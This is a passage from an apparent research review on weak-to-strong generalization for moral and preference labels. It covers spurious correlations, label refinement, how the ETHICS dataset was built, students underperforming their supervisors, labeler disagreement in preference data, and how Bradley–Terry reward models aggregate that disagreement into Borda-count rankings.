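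Charikar and colleagues also suggest choosing among supervisors by subtracting the misfit from each supervisor's error and picking the one with the smallest result. They tried this with eight small models that predicted how readily molecules dissolve in fat. The rule picked the supervisor that produced the best student, although its ranking of the others was imperfect. However, calculating a supervisor's error requires true answers, and moral labelers cannot measure these as chemists can. A developer could estimate the error from a sample of items on which labelers agreed after reviewing their mistakes. If two groups of labelers were equally accurate, the theory favors the group whose mistakes the student cannot reproduce.

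### Misleading patterns in the data

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but is not the reason for the label. For example, most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so a classifier may learn to recognize the background. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, asked whether a strong student learns to rely on such correlations from its weak supervisor. They compared the share of unusual cases, such as a cow on sand, in the supervisor's training data with the share in the data it labeled for the student.

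In the mathematical model, the student always improves on its supervisor if unusual cases make up the same share of both their datasets and the student has enough weak labels. If the shares differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it can disappear no matter how many weak labels the student gets. For example, the student fails to improve when 40% of the supervisor's cases and 10% of the student's are unusual, if the unusual cases are distinct enough from the usual ones. Experiments on four image datasets followed the same trend. When the supervisor had seen few unusual images, giving the student a balanced set made its gain smaller.

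A developer of moral training data could run into the same problem. Suppose the weak supervisor is a small model that learned from stories in which "without paying" nearly always described a theft. The developer notices this and gives the student many stories about people who take discarded goods, but the supervisor labels these stories badly. If the image results carry over, the developer needs better labels for the new stories rather than more labels from the same supervisor.

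Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that does not require identifying the unusual cases. After ordinary training, they keep the items on which the student is most confident and retrain it on these with a noise-tolerant loss, (1 − p^q) / q, where p is the probability that the student gives to the weak label and q is a number between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a label that the student considers very unlikely can have a large effect on training. If p is 1%, cross-entropy is 4.6, while the noise-tolerant loss with q at 0.5 is 1.8 and cannot exceed 2. The remedy improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, and both the selection of items and the new loss contributed.

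Burns and colleagues had found no improvement from using the noise-tolerant loss without selecting items. Keeping only the labels that the *supervisor* was most confident about had helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

If the student has learned how labelers split on moral items, it will be least confident about the contested ones, so selecting confident items will filter them out. The retrained student then learns only from items on which people agree, and its verdicts on contested items depend on how it generalizes from the agreed ones.

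### Relabeling and its limits

A developer can also let the strong model correct the labels before training. In label refinement, the model sees weakly labeled examples, infers the task, and gives a new answer for each item. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) analyzed this approach mathematically in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. They assume that each answer comes from one of several hidden concepts, and that adapting a model to a task changes only how often it uses each concept. Under these assumptions, refinement and ordinary training on weak labels both leave an error that more data cannot remove.

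Refinement fails because the model cannot always tell from flawed labels which concept lies behind them, so its new answers mix in the wrong concepts. Suppose the concepts are two moral outlooks, and the 60% of people who hold the first condemn an act while the other 40% accept it. If the model mistakes one outlook for the other 10% of the time, it will label the act "wrong" in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of cases. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels would also give 58%.

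Somerstep and colleagues show that a procedure based on deconvolution, which undoes this mixing, could in principle recover the correct answers, though they describe it as idealized and possibly impractical. Gordon and colleagues use the same idea to correct for slips in toxicity labels, but they could estimate the slip rate from repeated labels. Nobody has an equally simple way to measure how often a model misreads an outlook.

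*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor needs to be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The student should not train for too long on weak labels. Burns and colleagues had earlier found that, on language tasks, stopping at the best moment raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, but they could identify that moment only by checking against the correct labels.

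### What to expect from moral labeling errors

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which mainly make measurements less reliable, from systematic errors, which can bias conclusions even in a large sample. The errors psychologists have found in moral judgments can be of either type, depending partly on how the developer collects the labels.

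Training should remove most slips if the student sees many similar items. But if labelers misjudge long stories because they skim them, the student can learn to make the same mistakes on long stories, as happened when Burns and colleagues flipped the labels of the longest texts.

With order effects, it helps that the student does not see what the labeler read beforehand. If each labeler gets the items in a separate random order, the effect on any one item varies in a way the student cannot predict, so training removes the variation but not the average effect. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment, people rated diverting the trolley at 3.2 when they judged it first and 4.2 when they judged it second. A student trained on equal numbers of both ratings would learn 3.7, which may not be anybody's considered view. If everyone judged the cases in the same order, the student would learn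 3.2 or 4.2, and the data would not show that the other order gives a different rating.

Framing effects are harder to remove because the student usually reads the same words as the labeler. Suppose a developer randomly gives half the labelers "takes two loaves without paying" and the other half "saves two loaves from the bin". If each label stays attached to the version its author read, the student can learn that harsher wording leads to harsher verdicts. To prevent this, the developer also has to hide the wording from the student, for instance by attaching all the labels to one neutral version. The student will then learn the average of the two groups' answers, which has the same weakness as the average of 3.2 and 4.2.

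False beliefs shared by many labelers cause systematic errors. Suppose some labelers reject gifts of old bread because they wrongly think it is unsafe, and everyone else approves. If 30% hold this belief, the majority outvotes them, but if 70% do, collecting more labels only makes the student more certain of the wrong answer. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which concerns errors in scientific datasets, concludes that no purely statistical method can distinguish a systematic error from the truth once most of the data contain it. Its remedy is to use the laws of physics or the history of each figure. For moral labels like these, a developer would need the facts about food safety and a record of what each labeler believed.

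A strong student may have already learned those facts. The confidence loss might then let it keep the right answer even when most labels contradict it, much as students did on factual tasks. This is the best prospect for correcting widespread false beliefs through training alone, but it depends on the student answering from what it has learned about food safety rather than predicting what people usually say.

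| Labeling error | Can the student predict it? | Gain to expect from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | No, unless lapses follow length or keywords | Large, with many similar items |
| Order effect, separate random order for each labeler | No | The variation disappears, but the average shift remains |
| Order effect, one order for everyone | Yes, if the order follows the topics | Little or none |
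| Framing effect, random wordings hidden from the student | No | The variation disappears, but the average shift remains |
| Framing effect, student reads the labeler's wording | Yes | Little or none |
| False belief held by a minority | Partly | Large, if the student follows the majority |
| False belief held by most labelers | Yes | Little or none, unless the student's own knowledge prevails |

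These expectations come from theory and from experiments on tasks that mostly had factual answers. They all assume there is a right answer for the student to recover.

### A 58% split

Value disagreement breaks that assumption. Suppose that 60% of people consider an act wrong after reflection and 40% do not, and that everyone mistakenly gives the label opposite to their own view 10% of the time. The share of "wrong" labels is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%. If everyone considers the act in another item wrong and the error rate is the same, 90% of that item's labels are "wrong". The table shows how different methods treat the two items.

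| Share or probability of "wrong" | Divided item | Agreed item |
|---|---|---|
| What people think on reflection | 60% | 100% |
| Labels, and a student that reproduces their split | 58% | 90% |
| After correcting for slips | 60% | 100% |
| Target of the confidence loss, α = 0.75 | 89.5% | 97.5% |
| After full hardening | 100% | 100% |

The confidence-loss row assumes that the student's own guess on both items hardens to "wrong".

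Hardening fully corrects the agreed item, because all of its dissenting labels were slips. On the divided item, 42% of the labels are "not wrong", but only 6 percentage points of that are slips. The other 36 points are people's real judgments, and hardening overrides them as if they were slips too. Under the confidence loss, the divided item ends up at 89.5% "wrong", almost the same as the share of "wrong" labels on the agreed item. Anyone who saw only the student's answer would think that nearly everyone condemned the act.

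The verdict can also depend on the other items in the batch, the small group of examples a model processes together during training. Burns and colleagues set the cutoff for hardening so that exactly half of each batch rounded to 1, since their datasets contained equal numbers of both answers. In a batch of 32 with 15 items at 90% and 16 at 10%, the divided item ranks sixteenth and becomes "wrong". If the batch instead has 16 items at 90% and 15 at 10%, it ranks seventeenth and becomes "not wrong". For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues advise using the supervisor's predictions to estimate the proportion that should round to 1. This would replace the fixed half, but the verdict would still depend on how the item ranks against the others.

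Misfit theory also does not determine which verdict is right. Each side of the dispute could score the answers by its own key, counting "wrong" as 1 and "not wrong" as 0, and squaring the errors.

| | Error by the key of those who say "wrong" | Error by the key of those who say "not wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Individual labels | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Student that predicts 58% | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Student hardened to "wrong" | 0 | 1 |

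The misfit between the individual labels and the student that predicts 58% is 0.24. As the theorem guarantees, the student's error is lower than the labels' error by that amount, on both keys. This is an improvement only in the sense that a prediction between two opposite verdicts is closer to each of them than they are to each other. Hardening the prediction lowers the error by a further 0.18 on one key and raises it by 0.66 on the other.

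Both sides can accept moving the student from 58% to 60%, because the new figure describes what people think more accurately. Moving it from 60% to 100% applies majority rule. A developer may have good reasons for adopting that rule, but the student's greater capability is not one of them.

A method that hardens the label on every item does not separate label errors from value disagreement. A 58% split could also arise if everyone considered the act wrong but mislabeled it by accident 42% of the time. Having the same people label items twice would distinguish these cases, because people who slipped that often would contradict themselves on about 49% of repeats, compared with 18% if they slipped 10% of the time. If the 42% came from a false belief instead, the developer could find out only by correcting that belief in a sample of labelers and checking whether their labels changed.

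## Weak-to-strong experiments on moral benchmarks

Most weak-to-strong experiments use questions with factual answers, but a few use moral ones. The moral questions usually come from ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 short scenarios that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. They kept only items on which labelers largely agreed, so experiments on ETHICS can test whether a student model recovers a consensus, but not what it does when people's values differ.

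### Building the ETHICS dataset

Hendrycks and colleagues recruited workers from the United States, Canada and Britain through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers who passed a qualification test wrote the scenarios, and other workers relabeled them. For longer stories, the researchers used a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong.

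| Part | What labelers decided | Rule for keeping an item |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim to deserve something, is reasonable | 4 of 5 labelers agree |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a duty attached to a role, is reasonable | 4 of 5 labelers agree |
| Virtue ethics | Whether a character trait fits a person's behavior | 3 of 3 labelers agree |
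| Utilitarianism | Which experience is more pleasant | A majority of 7 labelers agree with the ranking |
| Commonsense morality, short | Whether the narrator did something clearly wrong | 4 of 5 labelers agree |
| Commonsense morality, long | Whether the narrator was in the wrong | 95% of at least 100 votes agree |

Not all of these are strictly moral labels. In the justice part, a justification counted as reasonable if labelers could easily imagine an ordinary reasonable person offering it. In the utilitarianism part, labelers ranked experiences from the perspective of a typical American. A labeler could answer either question correctly while personally disagreeing with the answer. Labelers judged directly whether someone did wrong only in the commonsense part.

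Hendrycks and colleagues also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and removed highly political or sexual Reddit posts. They assumed ordinary circumstances when an item was underspecified, so breaking into a building counts as wrong even though a firefighter might have a good reason to do it.

### What the selection removes

Having five people relabel each item still leaves in many items that divide the public. Suppose 60% of the public would call an act wrong and 40% would not. If five people drawn at random label it, at least four will agree about 42% of the time. In about a fifth of those cases, most of the labelers would have sided with the public minority. The choice of topics and the request for clear cases probably removed more disagreement than the relabeling did. The 95% rule for Reddit posts is much stricter, although voters can see earlier comments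 and may follow them.

The researchers set aside about 1,000 Reddit stories on which the votes had split roughly evenly, and left them unlabeled, to test whether models were less confident about contested cases than about clear ones. The three models had AUCs of 56% to 69% on this test, where guessing gives 50%. Those models date from 2020 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

Some disagreement remains among the items Hendrycks and colleagues kept. When ten workers from India relabeled each short commonsense item in the test set, their majority verdict matched the original label 93.9% of the time. The researchers suspect many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings rather than cultural differences.

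In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) relabeled 500 ETHICS items that seemed to require moral judgment. They chose these because they found that superficial word cues or general knowledge could settle many of the others. Three people labeled each item, and any two agreed 88.1% of the time. If everyone shared the same settled view of each item but slipped 7.6% of the time, the rate estimated from the repeated dilemmas, two people would agree only 86% of the time. Slips could therefore explain all of this disagreement, although people probably slip less often on such simple items.

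Like ETHICS, *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset with similar categories, excludes items with split verdicts. When a student moves closer to the labels on datasets like these, few people would dispute that it has improved, but only because the researchers left out most of the items whose labels people would dispute.

### Hidden names and near-perfect scores

Burns and colleagues included four ETHICS sets (justice, deontology, virtue and utilitarianism), but not the commonsense part, among the 22 language datasets in the first weak-to-strong project. They plotted the results for each dataset but replaced the names with randomly ordered numbers, citing confidentiality, so readers can't tell which curves belong to moral tasks. The medians across all 22 datasets don't show how students did on the moral sets, because they could have done badly on all four without moving the median much.

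EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, repeated the experiment with public models and named some of the datasets. It used Qwen1.5 0.5B as the weak supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The student beat its supervisor on 21 of 25 datasets. On the other four, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model all had an AUC above .999. Three of these were ETHICS sets, and the fourth was OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science.

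With scores this high, there is almost no gap to recover, so PGR is meaningless. If the supervisor scores .9992, the student .9990 and the ceiling model .9996, PGR is −50%, although the three models perform almost identically. EleutherAI excluded the four datasets from its other results.

A model with half a billion parameters is unlikely to have learned to make moral judgments this well. If a model's scores for the two answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of .999 corresponds to an accuracy above 98%. The best model that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on the labels in 2020, ALBERT-xxlarge, got every item right in 59.9% of the four-item justice groups. It made at least one mistake in each of the other groups, so it got at most 90% of individual items right. The same calculation gives at most 91% for deontology and 93% for virtue. The people who relabeled the 500 items agreed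 with each other only 88% of the time.

Qwen1.5 is newer and learned from far more text, which could account for some of the difference. Its original training text may also have included the ETHICS items. But memorization is less likely in such a small model, and the identical result on OpenBookQA suggests a problem with how the datasets were prepared rather than anything about morality. Researchers have to write code that rearranges the items in each dataset into yes-or-no questions, and this code can leave a clue to the answer. For example, workers wrote the utilitarianism scenarios in order of pleasantness, so a conversion that preserved the order could give the answer away.

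EleutherAI does not identify the three ETHICS sets or explain the scores. A researcher could look for an artifact by shuffling the words within each item and retraining the small model. If its AUC stayed near .999, the model could not be relying on the meaning of the scenarios. Until someone finds the cause, these scores are not evidence about moral judgment in either model.

### Students that fall below their supervisors

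Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, report a more informative result on the commonsense part of ETHICS. They trained some students in the ordinary way, on one supervisor answer per item. For others, they asked the supervisor each question several times with the answer choices in different orders, and trained the student only on the half of the items that the supervisor answered most consistently.

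| Supervisor | Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Ordinary training | Filtered labels | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | 79.0% | 67.2% | 76.5% | 84.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | 79.0% | 73.4% | 82.0% | 89.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | 79.0% | 60.5% | 80.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 85.9% | 86.5% |

With ordinary training, all four students did worse than their supervisors on the moral items, though they all beat their supervisors on a general-knowledge test. Filtering the labels raised every student's accuracy on the moral items, and two of the students then overtook their supervisors.

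Copying the supervisor's mistakes cannot explain the losses. A student that reproduced all of Llama 2 7B's mistakes would score 79%, but Llama 3 8B scored 60.5%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. It could do better, since it reached 86.5% when trained on correct labels. The supervisor may have favored whichever answer came first or last, and the student may have learned this preference instead of the moral task. Varying the order of the choices would have weakened that preference. Guo and Yang's results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

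### Toxicity, safety and legal reasoning

In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) moved from general benchmarks to tasks closer to AI safety. Their models were very small by current standards. GPT-2 small supervised GPT-2 medium on safety and legal reasoning, and the toxicity experiments used GPT-1 and GPT-2.

In the safety task, models sorted 11,468 prompts into safe and unsafe. The supervisor scored .725, the student .750 and the ceiling model .863, which gives a PGR of 18%. Combining several supervisors' votes raised their score to .731 and the student's to .754. PGR fell slightly, to 17%, because the supervisors gained more than the student, though Ye and colleagues describe the result as an improvement.

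In the toxicity task, models continued a piece of text, and an automated system called Perspective API scored the continuations for toxicity. Lower scores are better. The supervisor averaged .259, the student .222 and the ceiling model .200. Ye and colleagues report a PGR of .373, but their own formula gives

(.222 − .259) / (.200 − .259) ≈ .63.

The published number is the share of the gap that remained, so the student did better than they reported.

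In the legal task, models decided whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a question. The student again beat its supervisor.

None of these tasks shows what a student does when people disagree about values. The legal task concerns relevance, and the toxicity scores come from a single automated judge, which gives one score even to comments that people would disagree about. In the safety data, a model could also partly separate safe prompts from unsafe ones by their style, because the unsafe prompts came mainly from collections of harmful requests, while ChatGPT wrote many of the safe ones when asked for "safe and useful prompts".

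### The student's own moral leanings

A student's moral leanings from earlier training can also pull it away from its supervisor's labels. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, measured how closely such leanings match the ETHICS labels. They used models trained only to predict text and an algorithm that needs no human labels. The algorithm searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other.

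The labels matched those in ETHICS surprisingly well. Llama 3.1 8B was 86% accurate on commonsense morality, about 80% on justice and deontology, and 60% on utilitarianism. The 70B version was about 94% accurate on justice and deontology and 82% on utilitarianism. Models fine-tuned on these labels usually did about as well as models fine-tuned on human labels.

This makes weak-to-strong results on ETHICS hard to interpret. A student that already leans toward the consensus can raise its score by ignoring its supervisor. Burns and colleagues call a related problem pretraining leakage, because their students had already learned from text by people who can do the tasks. On consensus items, a student that corrects its supervisor's errors and one that applies its own moral views will often give the same answers. Models may also have memorized parts of ETHICS, which has been public since 2020.

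Agreement is much lower on ambiguous items. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) divided scenarios into those where most people prefer to follow a moral rule, those where most prefer to break it, and those where people are split. Even the model that agreed best with people put only 65% of scenarios in the same category as people did. The models also differed in how they responded to changes in context, so a developer cannot assume that all strong students have the same leanings.

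*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the evidence, describes models as generally consequentialist, averse to harm and biased toward Western norms. This description is hard to reconcile with the omission bias that Cheung and colleagues found.

### Same verdict, different reasons

Models can also reach the same verdicts as people for different reasons. Machidon and colleagues asked people and models to choose the reasons for their answers. The three strongest models in their study (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of items. On deontology items, however, models most often called an excuse "morally wrong", while people most often called it "irrelevant".

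For example, one character asks whether they are supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and another replies, "No because I stole this car." All the people and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three people said it had nothing to do with the toll, while every model's answer cited the theft as the problem. A new item could separate these reasons by having the driver say, "No, because I have a stolen toll pass," which is relevant to paying cash but still immoral. Someone who objected only to irrelevance might accept this excuse, but someone who objected to theft would not.

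In another item, a seller claims to deserve good publicity from a customer because he sold the customer a nice truck. All three human labelers found the claim reasonable, but the three strongest models did not. Machidon and colleagues suggest that the models required a more formal entitlement. Neither side seems to have misread the item or got a fact wrong, so a student that rejected the claim would be applying a different standard of what people owe each other. The models' stated reasons are only indirect evidence of this, because those reasons may not have produced the verdicts.

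Chun (2026), in *Moral Orientation and Calibration*, a poster at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, separates two ways in which a model's judgments can differ from people's. The study compared 40 models with human annotators on 3,032 online comments from a hate-speech dataset. For each type of target, such as a religion or a political group, Chun estimated how strongly six moral concerns, including harm and fairness, predicted the severity of people's ratings and of each model's. The weights form two lists of six numbers, R for people and C for the model. Chun compares their direction and their size:

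orientation = ½ (1 + cosine of the angle between R and C)

calibration error = the square root of the average squared difference between R and C

Suppose people give harm a weight of 0.4, fairness 0.1 and everything else zero. A model with weights of 0.2 and 0.05 has them in the same proportion but half as large, so its orientation is 1, the maximum, and its calibration error is 0.08. A model with the two weights swapped, 0.1 for harm and 0.4 for fairness, has an orientation of 0.74 and a calibration error of 0.17.

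Annotators whose priorities matched the human pattern also tended to react with the usual strength. This link was much weaker in models. Of the 13 models that looked close to people on both measures in their median category, 12 had at least one category where their weights looked normal in size but not in direction. Among commercial models, these cases were concentrated in politics.

Chun describes a mismatch in direction as responding to the "wrong things", but the standard is the average of one dataset's annotators, so a person with unusual values would also differ from it. The close link among people may also be partly due to the method, since annotators' ratings helped define the pattern they were compared with. Chun acknowledges that the study does not cover contested topics outside hate speech and that the six concerns are a rough description of a text, not a validated psychological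 scale.

### An experiment to separate correction from leaning

None of these experiments can show whether a student that departs from moral labels has corrected a mistake or substituted its own values. A researcher could find out by training copies of the same student under supervisors with opposing values.

1. Collect two sets of items. In the first, some labelers made mistakes that they withdrew after learning the facts, as with Ben and the best-before date. In the second, two groups of labelers continue to disagree after review, as Elif and the item's author do.
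2. Record the strong model's verdicts on all items before training, using several wordings and answer orders so that framing biases do not pass for moral leanings.
3. Train one weak supervisor on each group's labels. Both supervisors should also learn the same factual mistakes.
4. Train a copy of the strong model on each supervisor's labels and compare the two students on new items of both types.

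| What the student does | Items with a factual mistake | Contested items |
|---|---|---|
| Copies its supervisor | Repeats the mistake | Gives the verdict of its supervisor's group |
| Corrects errors but keeps the group's values | Gives the verdict that labelers reached after learning the facts | Gives the verdict of its supervisor's group |
| Applies its own leanings | Gives whatever verdict it leaned toward before training | Gives the same verdict whichever group supervised it |

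Suppose two supervisors give opposite verdicts on 200 contested items, but their students agree on 120 of them. Exactly one student must have departed from its supervisor on each of those 120. If 108 of the shared verdicts match the strong model's answers before training, the model's own leanings are the likely cause. If only about half match, something else must have made the students agree, such as a quirk in the wording of the items. The confidence loss, which rewards a student for being confident in its own answer, should increase the number of shared verdicts.

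A student could still answer the factual items correctly because of a general leaning, such as approving of gifts. To rule this out, the researcher could change "best-before" to "use-by" in the bakery story, which would mean the bread might be unsafe. This change should make a student more critical of the gift if it understands the facts, but not if it simply approves of generosity. The researcher could also use Chun's measures to compare the weight each student gives to different moral concerns with the weights of both groups of labelers.

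The researcher would also need to show the labelers some of the verdicts where a student disagreed with their group, along with the student's reasons. If the labelers withdrew their labels after reading the facts but not after reading a moral argument, that would support treating the student's disagreements on factual items as corrections. The researcher would need to check these retractions in the same way as any others that a model obtains.

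Repeating the experiment with a student from another developer would help separate the influence of the labels from that of earlier training. If two students learned from identical labels but gave opposite verdicts on a contested item, the labels alone could not explain the difference.

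## Training on preferences from people who disagree

Most items in the ETHICS dataset have a verdict that nearly everyone accepts. But when developers collect data to train assistants, labelers compare two AI answers to anything from a recipe request to a question about disciplining a pet, and they often disagree about which is better. What a model learns from these choices depends on how the developer combines them.

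### From choices to scores

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. Developers commonly train it with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a labeler chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by 1 and 88% if A leads by 2. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If 70% of labelers choose A, the best-fitting lead is about 0.85.

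Every answer gets a single score that applies to everyone. If half the labelers strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the two answers get equal scores, just as they would if nobody could tell them apart. Many developers lose even more information by keeping only the majority's choice, which makes a 3–1 split look the same as a unanimous verdict.

### A small gain on ChatGPT's preference data

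In 2023, Burns and colleagues ran their weak-to-strong experiment on comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor and the student were fairly close in size. On language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than 50%.

PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points when the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without revealing which answers people had preferred. When they also stopped the training at the best moment, which again required the correct labels, PGR reached between 30% and 40%. They left the difference between reward models and language tasks as an open question.

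Disagreement among labelers is one possible explanation. The "correct" label for each comparison was the choice a labeler made, so no model could be right every time on comparisons that divide people.

Random slips in the test labels would not lower PGR, however, because they shrink the student's and the ceiling model's leads over the supervisor by the same proportion. Suppose the supervisor matches people's settled preferences on 70% of comparisons, the student on 80% and the ceiling model on 90%, which gives a PGR of 50%. If 20% of the test labels are slips, the three scores become 62%, 68% and 74%, and PGR is still (68 − 62) / (74 − 62) = 50%.

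Differences in taste could lower it, because the student may not have learned what a particular group of labelers likes. A strong model has often already learned the answer to a science question, so even poor labels can train it to give that answer. It is less likely to have learned how long an answer OpenAI's labelers wanted. Suppose labelers agree on 60 of 100 comparisons and split 65 to 35 on the other 40. The table shows how many labels each model would match on average if only the ceiling model had learned the majority's taste and the other two matched the majority on half of those 40.

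| | 60 agreed comparisons | 40 split comparisons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 48 | 20 | 68 |
| Student | 54 | 20 | 74 |
| Ceiling model | 54 | 26 | 80 |

The student recovers the whole gap on the agreed comparisons and none of it on the split ones, so its overall PGR is 50%. For taste alone to lower PGR to 10% in this way, split comparisons would have to account for nine-tenths of the gap.

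The extra text training helped without changing the labels, which suggests that disagreement is not the whole explanation. But some answers in that text may have come from people or stronger models, and the student could have learned labelers' preferences from those answers.

A researcher could test whether disagreement is the explanation by having several people label each comparison and calculating PGR separately for unanimous and split comparisons. If it is, students should do about as well on the unanimous ones as they do on language tasks. Split comparisons may simply be harder, so the researcher would need a second test. They could take a language task with known answers, relabel some items by a different convention, and check whether PGR falls toward 10%.

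### Why labelers prefer different answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why people disagree about AI answers, using two datasets with several labels for each comparison. MultiPref contains about 10,000 comparisons, each judged by four people. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000, and three to five people scored each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues called a comparison diverging if people disagreed about which answer was better, unless everyone saw at most a slight difference. By this definition, 39% of comparisons diverged in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

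The researchers read 100 diverging comparisons from each dataset to draw up a list of causes. Three of them then classified 50 more from each to check whether they applied the list consistently, and their agreement was moderate. The shares of comparisons attributed to each cause add up to more than 100% because a comparison can have several causes.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
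|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request is underspecified | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Claims that the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
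| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Made-up facts, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as length, complexity and underspecified requests influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than labelers' errors.

The "errors" in the table are errors in the AI answers, which labelers may miss or weigh differently. Overlooking a made-up fact is a correctable error, but a labeler may also notice it and still prefer the answer for other reasons. The category therefore mixes correctable errors with genuine disagreement. Correctable errors can also occur in the other categories. For example, someone who skims both answers might choose the shorter one and regret it after reading them properly.

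Nobody asked the labelers why they made their choices or whether they stood by them. Almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a researcher looking for a reason people disagreed will usually find one. Classifying a sample of comparisons on which labelers agreed would show whether these differences are more common when people disagree.

Slips could also produce a lot of disagreement. The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies a slip rate of 20% under the equal-slips model. If four people shared the same settled preference but slipped that often, at least one would dissent on 59% of comparisons, more than the 39% in MultiPref. This calculation is rough because it uses a small sample from a different project, and MultiPref's 39% excludes comparisons where everyone saw at most a slight difference. Still, the amount of disagreement is not enough to show that labelers'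 preferences really differ.

Disagreement about refusals is the closest to moral disagreement. In one comparison, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer says there are none, and the other lists some. Safety concerns influenced 16% of the disagreements in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2. The difference may be because MultiPref includes prompts from a collection about harmful behavior, so neither figure shows how often moral disagreement arises in preference data generally.

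### Clear winners where people disagree

When people disagree about which answer is better, a reward model could at least give both answers similar scores. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models in the usual way and found that the score gaps were almost as large on diverging comparisons as on agreed ones. One model, trained on HelpSteer2 to predict helpfulness from 1 to 5, had an average gap of 1.57 points when labelers agreed on the better answer and 1.22 when they diverged. The average gap was 1.34 when labelers strongly preferred opposite answers.

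The researchers then tried to detect strongly diverging comparisons from the size of the gap. With the standard models, this worked slightly worse than guessing, with AUCs between .40 and .49. It made little difference whether they trained the models on the majority's choice or on every labeler's choice.

Language models that judge other models' answers behave similarly. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge that picked a winner in 73.1% of MultiPref comparisons where people agreed on the better answer and in 73.8% where they disagreed. When people disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse, the judge favored complying in 68% of cases and refusing in 18%, and called the rest ties.

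AI judges can distort rankings of AI systems when people disagree about which answer is better. Zhang and colleagues hand-checked the 50 prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, that were most likely to divide people. On 21 of them, some systems complied and others refused, and the judge always scored the answers that complied higher. A system designed to refuse whenever any user would consider an answer unsafe would lose points on all 21 prompts, even though some people would think it was right to refuse.

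### Pooled choices and the Borda count

Standard preference learning ranks answers even when labelers disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that it ranks them by Borda count when there is "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the training data, such as who the labeler is. Borda count is a voting rule that gives each option a point for every other option a voter ranks below it.

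With two answers, this is the same as majority rule, but the results can differ with three. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether Priya was right to give her neighbor the two loaves, and developers collect comparisons of three answers.

- *Fine:* she did nothing wrong.
- *Ask:* she should have asked the owner first.
- *Leave:* she should have left the bread alone.

Of the labelers, 60% rank these as Fine, Ask, Leave. The other 40% rank them as Ask, Leave, Fine. A majority therefore thinks Fine is the best answer, and it also beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. The Borda count, per 100 labelers, is:

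- Fine: 60 × 2 + 40 × 0 = 120
- Ask: 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140
- Leave: 60 × 0 + 40 × 1 = 40

Ask wins. A reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison gives the same ranking, for the following reason.

1. If an answer wins more often in the data than the model predicts, raising its score improves the fit. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins therefore equal its actual wins.
2. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins than one with a lower score.
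3. Ranking the answers by score is thus the same as ranking them by actual wins, which is the Borda count.

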